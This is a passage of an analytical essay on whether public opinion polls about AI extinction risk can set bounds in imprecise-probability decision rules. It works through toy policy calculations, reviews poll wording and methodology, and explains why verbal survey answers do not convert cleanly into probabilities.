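# Public opinion polls on AI extinction risk as an input to bounds on the probability of catastrophe

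## What would it mean to bound the probability of catastrophe with a poll?

Public opinion polls on AI extinction risk ask ordinary people how worried they are that artificial intelligence will end humanity, or how likely they think that is. Organisations that run them include YouGov (a polling firm), the AI Policy Institute (a US think tank that favours AI regulation) and Rethink Priorities (a research organisation). Journalists and campaigners mostly cite the results as a sign of the public mood, but policymakers might also use them to help estimate the risk. Policymakers have no agreed probability of catastrophe, so some theorists advise them to use a range of probabilities instead. Poll results might help set the upper and lower ends of that range.

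Estimates of the risk vary greatly. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The median expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts gave 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to distinguish from zero on the published graph. Well-known individuals differ even more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates ranging from 0 percent for the machine-learning pioneer Yann LeCun to almost 100 percent for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, with Geoffrey Hinton, another machine-learning pioneer, at about 50 percent.

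The tournament predates ChatGPT, but the gap has not closed since. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, the median ratings of expected harm were close together, but the probabilities for catastrophic outcomes differed sharply. The experts disagreed more about misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, than about cybercrime, because cybercrime has past cases to estimate from.

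Track records do not settle whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and the experts and superforecasters scored about the same. Even a long record would be a poor guide. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares two hypothetical forecasters who both know every true probability, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1 percent. Under the logarithmic score, a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better.

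### Sets of priors and their bounds

A prior is an assignment of probabilities that someone brings to a decision. When the evidence doesn't justify any single prior, a decision-maker can use a set of priors that they find plausible. The bounds on an event's probability are the lowest and highest probabilities that priors in the set assign to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each prior is one member's opinion and the members together make up one person's state of belief.

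The standard illustration is an urn with 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in some unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is one third, but the probability of drawing blue could be anywhere between bounds of 0 and two thirds. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of odds fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. A set of priors combined with a dislike of unknown odds fits both.

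With the urn, the bounds follow from the number of marbles. Nothing comparable exists for AI, so the set needs an admission rule: a stated rule that decides whose probabilities enter and in what form. Letting everyone in is not a workable rule. If one member gives extinction a probability of 0 and another gives it 1, the bounds are 0 and 1, and no evidence can ever narrow them. Bayes' rule shows why. For a hypothesis *H* and new evidence *E*,

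$$p(H \mid E) = \frac{p(E \mid H)\,p(H)}{p(E \mid H)\,p(H) + p(E \mid \text{not } H)\,(1 - p(H))}$$

A prior of 0 or 1 stays the same however strong the evidence. If one expert starts at 0 and another at 1, the bounds therefore stay at 0 and 1, which philosophers call belief inertia. Two survey respondents who answer 0% and 100% have the same effect.

### Choosing when the priors disagree

One way to choose with a set of priors is to require unanimity: *A* is better than *B* only if its expected value is at least as high under every prior in the set. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* contrasts this test, which often can't rank two options, with a worst-case test that ranks them even when the priors conflict. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has examined a related rule that permits any option unless some alternative beats it under every prior. According to a summary of his *Maximal Cluelessness*,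 we should doubt that this rule would oblige anyone to work on existential risk.

The worst-case test is maxmin expected utility, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put on an axiomatic footing in 1989. It ranks each option by its expected value under the prior that is worst for that option. If *C* is the set of priors and *u* measures how good an outcome is, then option *f* is at least as good as option *g* exactly when

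$$\min_{P \in C} \int u(f)\,dP \;\ge\; \min_{P \in C} \int u(g)\,dP$$

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions will choose in this way for some set *C*. The conditions include ranking all options consistently and treating a hedge, meaning a mixture of two equally good options, as no worse than either. The theorem derives the set from preferences, so a government can't use it to decide which priors belong in *C*. Anyone who wants to include or exclude the public's estimates needs a separate argument.

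A less gloomy rule, alpha-maxmin, weighs the worst case against the best. It scores an option as

$$\alpha \times (\text{worst-case expected value}) + (1 - \alpha) \times (\text{best-case expected value})$$

where alpha lies between 0 and 1. Setting alpha to 1 gives back maxmin. As *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) points out, the rule works directly on the set and asks for no further weighting of its members. That is convenient for a modeller, but it puts even more strain on the admission rule, since a crank and a careful forecaster count alike once both are in. Experiments suggest that people are only mildly pessimistic in this sense. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed the investment choices of 154 subjects who faced partly unknown odds, and the best-fitting alphas clustered just above one half. That describes students and small stakes. It hardly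 shows how cautious a government should be about extinction.

A toy example shows how much the upper bound can affect a decision. Suppose a government can allow companies to build a new kind of AI system or forbid it. In arbitrary units, forbidding it is worth 0, and building it is worth 10 if all goes well and −490 if everyone dies. If the probability of extinction is *p*, the expected value of building is 10(1 − *p*) − 490*p*, or 10 − 500*p*, which is positive as long as *p* is below 2 percent. Suppose the set contains two priors, 0.5 percent and 3 percent. Building is then worth 7.5 under the lower prior and −5 under the higher one. Under maxmin, the government compares −5 with 0 and forbids the system. If it had averaged the two priors, it would have used 1.75 percent, calculated that building was worth 1.25, and allowed the system.

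Under alpha-maxmin, the score of building is 7.5 − 12.5 × alpha, so the government forbids the system only if alpha is above 0.6. If the higher prior rises from 3 to 20 percent, the worst case falls to −90, and the government forbids the system at any alpha above about 0.08. It would then forbid the system even if it put 90 percent of the weight on the best case.

Priors between the extremes don't affect these results, so adding a thousand experts who all said 1 percent would change none of them. *Robust Asset-Liability Management* (2023), a finance paper, explains why this holds in general. An option's expected value is linear in the prior, so its minimum occurs at the extreme members of the set, and adding mixtures of them doesn't change it.

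The toy case has two limits. First, a higher upper bound changes the choice only if it crosses the break-even point. If extinction were worth −10 million instead of −490, the break-even point would be about one in a million, both of the original priors would already favour forbidding the system, and adding a still higher one would not change the choice. Second, the toy case gives forbidding a fixed value of 0, but real restrictions have no fixed value. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If one prior in the set reflected that view and gave forbidding a value of −10, maxmin would compare −5 for building with −10 for forbidding, and the government would build. Maxmin therefore favours restricting AI only when restriction is fairly safe under every prior in the set.

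### Three kinds of catastrophe

Bounds make sense only if all the priors concern the same event, but surveys on AI risk cover different events. Extinction means that every human dies. A mass-death catastrophe kills a great many people but leaves survivors. Loss of human control means that people no longer steer their own future, which could in principle happen without anyone dying.

Even surveys that ask about mass death define catastrophe differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years, which today would mean over 800 million people. The median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe of that size a 2 percent chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. The *Prioritization* study sets the threshold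 at a million deaths, and also counts $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights as catastrophic. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that, by this standard, the experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic outcomes if nobody acts over the next five years. Comparing these figures as probabilities of "AI catastrophe" would mean comparing events that differ several hundredfold in scale.

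In the 2022 tournament, the same people estimated the probability of both events by 2100. Superforecasters gave a median of 2.13 percent for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity and 0.38 percent for extinction. Experts gave medians of 12 and 3 percent. The choice of event alone therefore changes the answer by a factor of four to six. In the toy case, a government that mistook the superforecasters' catastrophe figure for their extinction figure would switch from building to forbidding.

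Even careful writers can confuse extinction with other catastrophes. *The Economics of p(doom)* presents the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six as a probability of human extinction, but Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which also includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopia. Pollsters add to the difficulty because some ask about the end of the human race and others ask about a "catastrophic event" without defining it.

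### Evidence, voice and acceptance

Even if the event is clearly defined, a poll could play different roles in a decision. It could be evidence about how large the risk is, give the people who bear the risk a say, or show what policy the public will accept.

These roles match an older debate about environmental hazards fairly well. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report on how US agencies should characterise risks, gives three rationales for involving the public: it makes decisions better informed, it is part of what democracy means, and it makes decisions easier to accept. The report credits these rationales to Daniel Fiorino, whose 1990 article listed public surveys among five ways for lay people to influence risk decisions, alongside public hearings, initiatives, negotiated rule making and citizens' review panels. But *Understanding Risk* mainly argues for deliberation,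 in which people consider evidence, exchange views and try to persuade one another. Poll respondents normally do none of this, so the report's conclusions don't automatically apply to polls.

A poll could change the bounds only by providing evidence about the risk or by adding respondents' own probabilities to the set that determines the bounds. What the public will accept affects which policies a government can carry out and how well they will work, but it does not show how dangerous the technology is. A forecaster might lower their risk estimate a little because they expect a frightened public to push governments to act. The public's fear would then inform the forecaster's own prior, but no respondent's probability would enter the set.

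Using a poll as evidence about the risk needs a different defence from using it to give the public a voice. To use lay estimates (probabilities stated by members of the general public, not selected for expertise or forecasting record) as evidence, one has to show that they tend to be higher when the risk is higher, or that they contain something the experts have missed. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge that makes their hunches more credible than anyone else's. This weakens the case for expert estimates without strengthening the case for lay ones, and the essay concludes that policymakers should not rely on such probabilities at all.

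The argument from voice can hold even if lay estimates are inaccurate, because it rests on the claim that people whose lives are at stake should have a say in what others do with them. Its weak point is that having a say in how much risk to run does not obviously mean having a say in how much risk there is. The two defences also imply different uses of the same numbers. If research showed that people overstate small risks tenfold, someone using a poll as evidence would divide the answers by ten, but someone using it to give the public a voice would have trouble explaining why the answers needed correcting before they could count.

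### How pollsters make a poll

Most polls on AI risk draw on opt-in panels, groups of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards. The pollster takes a sample from the panel and weights it to resemble the population. If people without a degree make up 60 percent of adults but only 40 percent of the sample, each of their answers counts one and a half times. Pew Research Center (2018) describes more elaborate methods, such as raking, which adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population on several characteristics at once. But weighting can correct only for what the pollster has measured. If panel members think more about technology than other people of the same age and education, the weights will not remove the difference.

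The alternative, which costs more, is to recruit a panel by drawing addresses or telephone numbers at random. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* bases the finding in its title on a comparison of six samples.

Polls usually come with a margin of error. For a random sample of *n* people of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, it is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 3 percentage points when half of 1,000 people agree. If the pollster drew many such samples, about 95 percent of them would give a result within that distance of the true share. Weighting can make the margin substantially larger, according to *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). The formula isn't justified for opt-in samples because, as Gallup explains, nobody knows how likely any given person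 was to end up in the panel. The pollster Gary Langer (2026) quotes AAPOR as calling a margin of sampling error on such a sample "misleading".

A poll's margin of error measures only how closely the sample matches the population. A poll of every adult in the country would have a margin of zero, but all of them could still be wrong about AI.

The margin of error can't replace the bounds either. Suppose 1,000 people give an average probability of 15 percent, with a margin of 1.5 points. The interval from 13.5 to 16.5 percent measures how precisely the survey estimates the public's average, and it shrinks as more people answer. The range of individual answers tends to widen, since each new respondent may be more extreme than all the others. Opt-in polls are also least reliable for extreme answers. Pew Research Center reports that bogus respondents, who rush through surveys for the reward, can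 cause large errors on questions about rare attitudes. A few people who click on 100 percent to finish sooner barely change the average, but if the admission rule allows individual answers, just one of them sets the upper bound at 100 percent.

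## What do polls that ask in words find, and how far does the wording decide it?

Most polls on AI extinction are verbal polls, in which respondents choose an answer such as "somewhat concerned" or "very likely" rather than state a number. The results vary widely. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In a poll taken around the start of June, only 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). One poll asked about concern and the other about likelihood, so the gap could exist even if opinion did not change over the summer.

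### What pollsters ask

Many pollsters ask about concern. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were, "if at all", that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Quinnipiac asked about a much weaker claim, that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, which could be true even if humanity survives. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) asks about worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, which could mean anything from a single death to extinction. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) asks about the danger that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI.

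Other polls ask how likely extinction is. They include the poll by the US opinion magazine The Argument that Jain describes, and one that YouGov ran for Yahoo in October 2025, which Android Central reported. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked about extinction from AI within 10 years and within 50. The polling firm Public First asked how large the risk is, in a poll for the news organisation Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), the answer options included "almost certain" and "significant".

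Some polls ask a softer question, whether AI could end humanity at all. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute found that 76 percent of voters believed AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Even someone who puts the probability at one in a thousand should agree with that. YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), a one-question British poll from 10 September, asked whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". That test is slightly stricter, but people can reasonably call either a 2 percent or a 60 percent chance realistic.

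Pollsters also ask people whether they agree with a statement. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 70 percent of voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The statement came from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, which published it in May 2023 with the signatures of many AI scientists and executives. Agreeing with it is a judgement about policy, and a person can want governments to work on a risk because it is terrible, without thinking it probable. Survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown.

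Some pollsters ask about AI alongside other causes of extinction. Rethink Priorities asked respondents to choose the single most likely cause, while YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let people pick up to three from a list.

The table shows the main results for the United States. Words in quotation marks are the pollsters' own, and the rest is paraphrase.

| Kind | Pollster and date | Question | Sample | Result |
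|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | YouGov, early April 2023 | AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 20,810 adults | 46% concerned (19% very, 27% somewhat) |
| Concern | YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | Nearly the same, after a screen for "impossible" | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% concerned (18% very, 28% somewhat) |
| Concern | YouGov, 18 February–1 March 2026 | "A technology" will end the human race | 2,177 adult citizens | 41% concerned, 45% not |
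| Concern | CBS News, September 2026 | AI models will act on their own to harm people | Americans | Most worry |
| Concern | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | Adults | 73% concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat) |
| Likelihood | YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | AI ending humanity, no date | 1,000 adult citizens | 44% at least somewhat likely |
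| Likelihood | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction from AI within 10 and 50 years | US public | 9% and 22% moderately likely or more |
| Likelihood | Yahoo/YouGov, 23–27 October 2025 | AI destroying humanity, no date | 1,770 adults | 53% likely |
| Likelihood | The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | Humanity going extinct because of AI | 3,008 registered voters | 27% likely |
| Size of risk | Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 2,064 adults | 63% moderate or greater |
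| Possibility | AI Policy Institute, 2023 | AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race" | Voters | 76% agree |
| Agreement | AI Policy Institute, 2023 | Reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | Voters | 70% agree |
| Ranking | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Single likeliest cause of extinction | US public | 4% choose AI |

### September 2026

Differences between polls from different years can reflect changes in wording or changes in opinion. The effect of wording is easier to isolate in September 2026, when several pollsters asked about AI within weeks of one another. There were also prominent warnings about AI that month. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) reports that two Anthropic employees who work on AI development put the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 10 percent. Public First did its survey that same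 week.

In the Public First poll, 17 percent of Americans called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, also gives the lower answers: 15 percent saw a small risk and 7 percent saw none. That leaves about 15 percent without an answer. A journalist can therefore report 17, 37, 63 or 78 percent from this one question, depending on which answers they count. The Express Tribune counted "moderate" and above, while Sputnik counted any risk at all. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) also counted "moderate" and above but described the result as fear, although two fifths of that 63 percent had chosen "moderate".

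Four of the scale's answers affirm some risk and only one denies it, and people without a firm view often choose the middle answer, which here is "moderate". The answers also measure different things, since "almost certain" describes a probability and "significant" describes how much a risk matters. A 1 percent chance that everyone dies is significant by most standards. It isn't obvious which answer the two Anthropic employees should have picked for their 10 percent.

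Quinnipiac's 73 percent is ten points higher than Public First's 63, but much of that gap may come from how the two pollsters treated people with no opinion. Only 2 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer, against roughly 15 percent of Public First's. Without those people, both figures come to 74 percent. The match is partly luck, since being somewhat concerned isn't the same as seeing a moderate risk. Still, it suggests that the handling of "don't know" alone can change a result by ten points. The interviewing method may affect how many people give no answer. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) describes a survey from May for which live interviewers telephoned 1,316 adults at random. If Quinnipiac did the same in September, people had to tell an interviewer that they had no view, whereas online respondents can often click a box.

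It's also unclear what Quinnipiac's respondents were afraid of. When the pollsters asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Many of the 73 percent may therefore have had in mind a government or terrorist group with AI-designed weapons. That could still lead to extinction, but it's a different risk from AI systems escaping human control, which an expert might be estimating.

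The polls disagree on how far Americans divide along political lines. In the Public First survey, 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60 percent of Donald Trump's voters. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18 to 21 September on how serious the risks of AI are in general, in which 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called them very serious. The gaps are 10, 17 and 24 points. The groups aren't quite the same, but the answers also differ in strength, and Republicans who accept a moderate risk may not choose "very serious".

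### Who asks, and why

A sponsor with a cause can choose wording that helps it. Of these organisations, the AI Policy Institute has the clearest interest, since a worried public strengthens its case for regulation. Rethink Priorities has ties to effective altruism, a movement where many people regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. The Argument promotes liberal politics. Quinnipiac University ran its poll with its own schools of computing and business. Politico, CBS and Yahoo publish news and have no declared campaign on AI, although alarming results attract readers. YouGov and Public First are companies that sell surveys.

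Wording predicts the results better than sponsorship does. The two organisations with the strongest interest in AI risk are the AI Policy Institute and Rethink Priorities, and they did not find the most alarm as a pair. The AI Policy Institute's 76 percent is high, but a university got 73 percent with a similarly soft question, and Rethink Priorities, which used deadlines and a forced choice, got the lowest figures in the table. Sponsors can still influence the results because they choose the wording, and an advocacy group can also choose which results to publicise. But a reader who knows that a figure comes from a "could eventually" question has most of the information needed to discount it, whoever paid for the poll.

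Advocacy groups do not always do the statistics worse. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), from a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, gives a margin of error of 4.2 points, while the simple formula for a random sample of that size gives 3.1. The larger margin is consistent with an allowance for weighting, in which case the weighted sample is about as informative as a random sample of 545 people. Public First's margin of 2.2 points is what the simple formula gives for 2,064 people, with no such allowance. Neither margin has a firm basis because these are online samples, but the advocacy group's is more cautious.

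### YouGov's test of its own question

Pollsters rarely check whether their question produced their result. YouGov did so in April 2023, after critics objected to a survey it had just published. In that survey of 20,810 adults, 46 percent were concerned about AI ending the human race. But YouGov had asked about this last, after asking whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether to pause AI development. The question about a pause quoted an open letter in which technology leaders warned of "profound risks to society and humanity", which might well have led people to report more concern.

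For the second survey, of 1,000 adult citizens, YouGov dropped the question on intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after the questions on extinction. It first asked how likely humanity was to end within various periods, and how concerned people were about that, whatever the cause. It then asked how likely each of nine possible causes, including AI, was to end humanity. Only respondents who didn't answer "impossible" for a cause were asked how concerned they were about it. Ten percent called extinction from AI impossible. Concern about extinction from AI was again 46 percent, and another firm, Conjointly, got similar results with the same question.

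This is good evidence against the critics' specific complaint, but weaker evidence that order doesn't matter, because YouGov changed several things at once between two separate samples. Removing the open letter may have lowered concern while the new questions about the end of humanity raised it, and these effects could have cancelled out. The screen for "impossible" probably did little, since people who think an event impossible would rarely have said it concerned them.

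YouGov tested the wording of the pause question more rigorously by randomly assigning respondents to one of three versions. With a bare question about a six-month pause, 57 percent were in favour and 22 percent against. With the original wording, which mentions the letter and its warning, 61 percent were in favour and 19 percent against. With a third version, which added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with enormous benefits, 60 percent were in favour and 20 percent against. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect here.

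That conclusion is reasonable for large effects. With about 333 people per version, however, the margin of error on a difference between two versions is more than 7 points, so the letter could have raised support by 10 points without YouGov being able to tell. Support for the original wording fell from 69 percent in the first survey to 61 percent in the second, less than a month later, which is a bigger gap than any between the three versions. The drop may be due to timing, since the first survey came out soon after the open letter, when it was still news, or to differences in the samples and the preceding questions.

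In the second survey, one in ten Americans were at least somewhat concerned about all nine listed causes of extinction, including asteroids, a global inability to have children and alien invasion. These people make up more than a fifth of the 46 percent who were concerned about AI. Their answers may be sincere, but they contain hardly any information about AI in particular. General anxiety can't account for the whole result, though. Among people who often used AI tools, 63 percent were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70 and 69 percent).

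### Naming a cause, a date or a rival

YouGov asked about the end of the human race before mentioning any cause, and 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned. The figures were higher for specific causes, at 46 percent for AI and 66 percent for nuclear weapons, even though extinction by nuclear weapons is one way for the human race to end. YouGov calls this an instance of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. The label doesn't fit perfectly, because concern isn't a probability and people can find a vivid danger more upsetting than an abstract one without contradicting themselves. Still, naming a cause makes people more concerned.

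The question about "a technology" seems to show the same thing. AI is a technology, so anybody concerned about AI ending humanity should be at least as concerned about a technology doing so. But in early 2026 YouGov found only 41 percent concerned about a technology, a lower share than among either liberals or conservatives in its latest figures for AI by name. The AI figures are more recent, so part of the difference may reflect a real change in opinion.

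Setting a time limit has a much larger effect. When YouGov asked in April 2023 about AI ending humanity, without a time limit, 44 percent thought it at least somewhat likely. In the same month, Rethink Priorities found that 22 percent thought extinction from AI moderately likely or more within 50 years, and 9 percent within 10. "Moderately likely" may be a higher bar than "somewhat likely", which could explain some of the drop from 44 to 22 percent, but only the period changed between the 22 and 9 percent results. YouGov's results for extinction from any cause also varied with the period, with 18 percent calling it at least somewhat likely within a decade and 51 percent within a millennium.

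Undated questions are therefore close to useless for decisions about a fixed period. A respondent who says that AI is likely to end humanity may be thinking of the next ten years or the next ten thousand. People may not settle on any period at all. In the same survey, 70 percent thought nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to end humanity at some point, yet only 51 percent thought humanity at least somewhat likely to end, by any means, in the next thousand years. Some of the 19 percent who were unsure about the thousand-year question probably made up their minds once YouGov named a cause. It is less likely that about a fifth of Americans expect nuclear war to end humanity, but only after the year 3000.

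The figure for AI falls further when people consider it alongside other causes. Only 4 percent of Rethink Priorities' respondents chose AI as the most likely cause of extinction, and 9 percent named it in an open-ended British survey. Neither result contradicts the 44 percent, because someone can think AI is somewhat likely to end humanity and that nuclear war is more likely to. In YouGov's survey, AI ranked fifth of nine in concern, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change.

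Unlike answers to the other questions, rankings imply something definite about probabilities. A person who picks nuclear war over AI implies that extinction from AI is no more likely than extinction from nuclear war. This gives no number for either, but anyone who ranks another cause first can't consistently put extinction from AI above 50 percent, as long as the causes exclude one another. Much depends on the format, however. In the survey behind YouGov's 2025 results, where people could pick up to three causes, nuclear war got 55 percent, climate change 34 and a pandemic 26. These alone add up to 115 percent, so none of them is comparable with a share from a question that allows only one choice.

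### Why the answers don't convert into probabilities

Anyone using these results in a set of priors would have to translate words into numbers. Concern can't be translated into a probability, even in principle, because it depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction would still mean 8 million expected deaths, so a person who believed in that chance could sensibly tick "very concerned". Another person might put the probability at 30 percent and feel little concern, out of fatalism or because they expect to be dead by then.

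In YouGov's second survey, people were not always concerned about the causes of extinction they thought likely. Sixty-two percent of Americans thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42 percent were concerned about it, presumably because some believers expect the end of the world and don't dread it. For AI the totals were almost equal, at 44 percent for likelihood and 46 percent for concern, but the same people did not necessarily give both answers.

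Questions about likelihood at least ask about probability, but people attach very different numbers to words like "likely". Sherman Kent, who helped run the CIA's estimates office, described the classic case in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. They differed this much even though they were professionals who had debated the text together, which survey respondents never do.

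Defining a probability term does not ensure that people will interpret it as defined. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assigns fixed ranges to its terms, so that "very likely" means a probability above 90 percent. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, had people read sentences from an IPCC report and state the probabilities they took the terms to mean. Their answers differed significantly from the official ranges, even when they could consult the definitions.

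The meaning of a probability word also depends on the event it describes. In *Base Rate Effects on the Interpretations of Probability and Frequency Expressions*, Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986) found that people read many phrases as higher probabilities when the phrases describe common events than when they describe rare ones. "Likely" snow suggests a higher figure in December than in October. Humans have never gone extinct, so respondents may call extinction "somewhat likely" at probabilities they would call unlikely for rain. If so, a conversion table drawn from weather forecasts or medical advice would overstate the probability they give to extinction from AI.

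Even a perfectly shared vocabulary would leave most of the uncertainty in place. Suppose that everyone who calls extinction "at least somewhat likely" gives it a probability of at least *t*, and everyone else gives it less than *t*. If a share *S* of the public uses the phrase, the public's average probability must lie in the range

$$S\,t \;\le\; \text{average} \;\le\; S + (1 - S)\,t$$

The lower end is reached if everyone who says "likely" puts the probability exactly at the threshold and everyone else puts it at zero. The upper end is reached if the first group puts it at 100 percent and everyone else puts it just under the threshold. With *S* at 44 percent, as in YouGov's survey, the results are as follows.

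| Threshold for "somewhat likely" | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 45% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 50% |
| 50% | 22% | 72% |

In the toy case of a government that can allow or forbid a new kind of AI system, the break-even probability was 2 percent. If "somewhat likely" starts at 1 percent, the poll results mean the public's average could be above or below 2 percent. If it starts at 10 percent, the average must be above 2 percent, and a government that acted on it would forbid the system. The decision thus depends on a threshold that respondents never stated and, if Kent's colleagues are any guide, don't agree on.

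Other answers from the same respondents cast doubt on whether "likely" expresses a considered probability. In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters called extinction from AI likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25 percent of voters called extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue, so more than nine in ten of those who expect AI to wipe out humanity care more about at least two other things. Most of the 6 percent who did name AI don't think extinction is likely and must have other worries about it. Jain and the analyst Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. That explains the low priority without making the 27 percent wrong. People may also feel that they can do nothing about extinction, or expect it only in the distant future. But if respondents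 meant that everyone they know will probably die, one would expect them to rank AI above the cost of living.

Some answers to the Yahoo survey also seem to conflict. According to Android Central, 61 percent of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that AI will keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", and 53 percent thought AI likely to destroy humanity. The two shares add up to 114 percent, so at least 14 percent of respondents gave both answers. These respondents could be consistent if, for instance, they expected humans to use an AI less intelligent than people to launch a nuclear war. It seems more likely that many of them judged each statement separately, by whether it sounded plausible.

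A few verbal answers come close to being numbers. "Impossible", which 10 percent of YouGov's respondents chose for AI, means a probability of zero if taken literally, and "almost certain", which 17 percent chose in the Public First poll, must mean something near 100 percent. These answers would also stretch the bounds furthest, and it is doubtful that they should be taken literally. In ordinary speech, people call an idea impossible when they mean that it isn't worth discussing, and the only way to find out whether they mean zero is to ask them for a number.

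## What probabilities do people give when asked for a number?

Numeric polls ask respondents for a probability directly, so nobody has to convert words into numbers. In the best-documented one on extinction from AI, Rethink Priorities asked American adults on 2 and 3 June 2023 for the percentage likelihood that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated from their answers that the median American would say 15 percent. The mean answer would be 26 percent and the most common about 1 percent, and 13 percent of people would say there was no chance.

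That last group is about as large as the 10 percent of YouGov's respondents who had called extinction from AI "impossible" two months earlier. This suggests that many people who call extinction impossible would also give it a probability of zero, although some people who answer zero may be rounding down a small probability.

### From 2,407 respondents to a national estimate

Rethink Priorities recruited respondents through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take studies for pay. The invitation mentioned only "a survey about current attitudes", so people with strong views on AI couldn't seek it out. Respondents earned about 76 cents for roughly four minutes. Of the 2,503 people in the sample, 2,407 consented, answered the questions and passed two attention checks.

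Prolific's members are not a cross-section of the country. To correct for this, Rethink Priorities used multilevel regression and poststratification, a method that pollsters also use to forecast elections. The researchers first fit a statistical model of how answers vary with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. They then use it to predict the answers of every kind of adult, such as white women in their thirties with a degree and a middling income in Georgia, and combine the predictions according to how many such people there are in census data. If *N<sub>j</sub>* is the number of adults of kind *j*, and *θ<sub>j</sub>* is the model's prediction for them, the national average is

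$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_j N_j\,\theta_j}{\sum_j N_j}$$

The word "multilevel" refers to how the model treats small groups. Suppose only three older men from Montana took the survey, and they answered 0, 5 and 90 percent. Simple weighting would use their average, 32 percent, to represent all older men in Montana. A multilevel model moves that figure towards the answers of older men in other states, and moves it further the smaller the group is.

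Like weighting, this method corrects only for the characteristics in the model. Rethink Priorities checked whether omitting time spent online mattered by reweighting the sample to include internet use, and the results barely changed. The sample still excludes people who never go online, about 7 percent of adults by a 2021 estimate. But even if all of them had answered zero, the mean would have fallen only from 26 to 24 percent. The way people produce their numbers is a much bigger problem than who was sampled.

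### One, 15 or 26 percent

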